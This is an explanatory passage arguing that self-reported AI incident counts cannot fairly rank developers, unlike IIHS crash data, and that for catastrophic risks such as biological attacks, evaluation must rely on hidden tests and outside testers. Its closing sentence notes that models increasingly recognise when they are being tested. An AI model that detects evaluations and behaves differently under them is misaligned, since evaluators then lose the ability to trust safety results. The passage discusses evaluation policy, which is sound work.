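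Incident counts are a poor basis for ranking AI developers. American police record crashes of every make of car, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate deaths per crash. AI developers keep their own records, decide what counts as an incident and differ greatly in how hard they look for incidents. A company that monitors its models closely may report more incidents than a careless one with a more dangerous model. A fair comparison would need a common definition of an incident, the total number of uses and an outsider with access to the records. Giving an outsider that access could expose customers' private conversations.

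Checking safety scores against real-world harm also comes too late for the worst dangers. IIHS needed years of fatal crashes to confirm that its ratings worked, but nobody can wait for biological attacks to find out whether a model's safeguards work. For those dangers, people have to rely mainly on hidden tests and outside testers, even though models are getting better at recognising tests.
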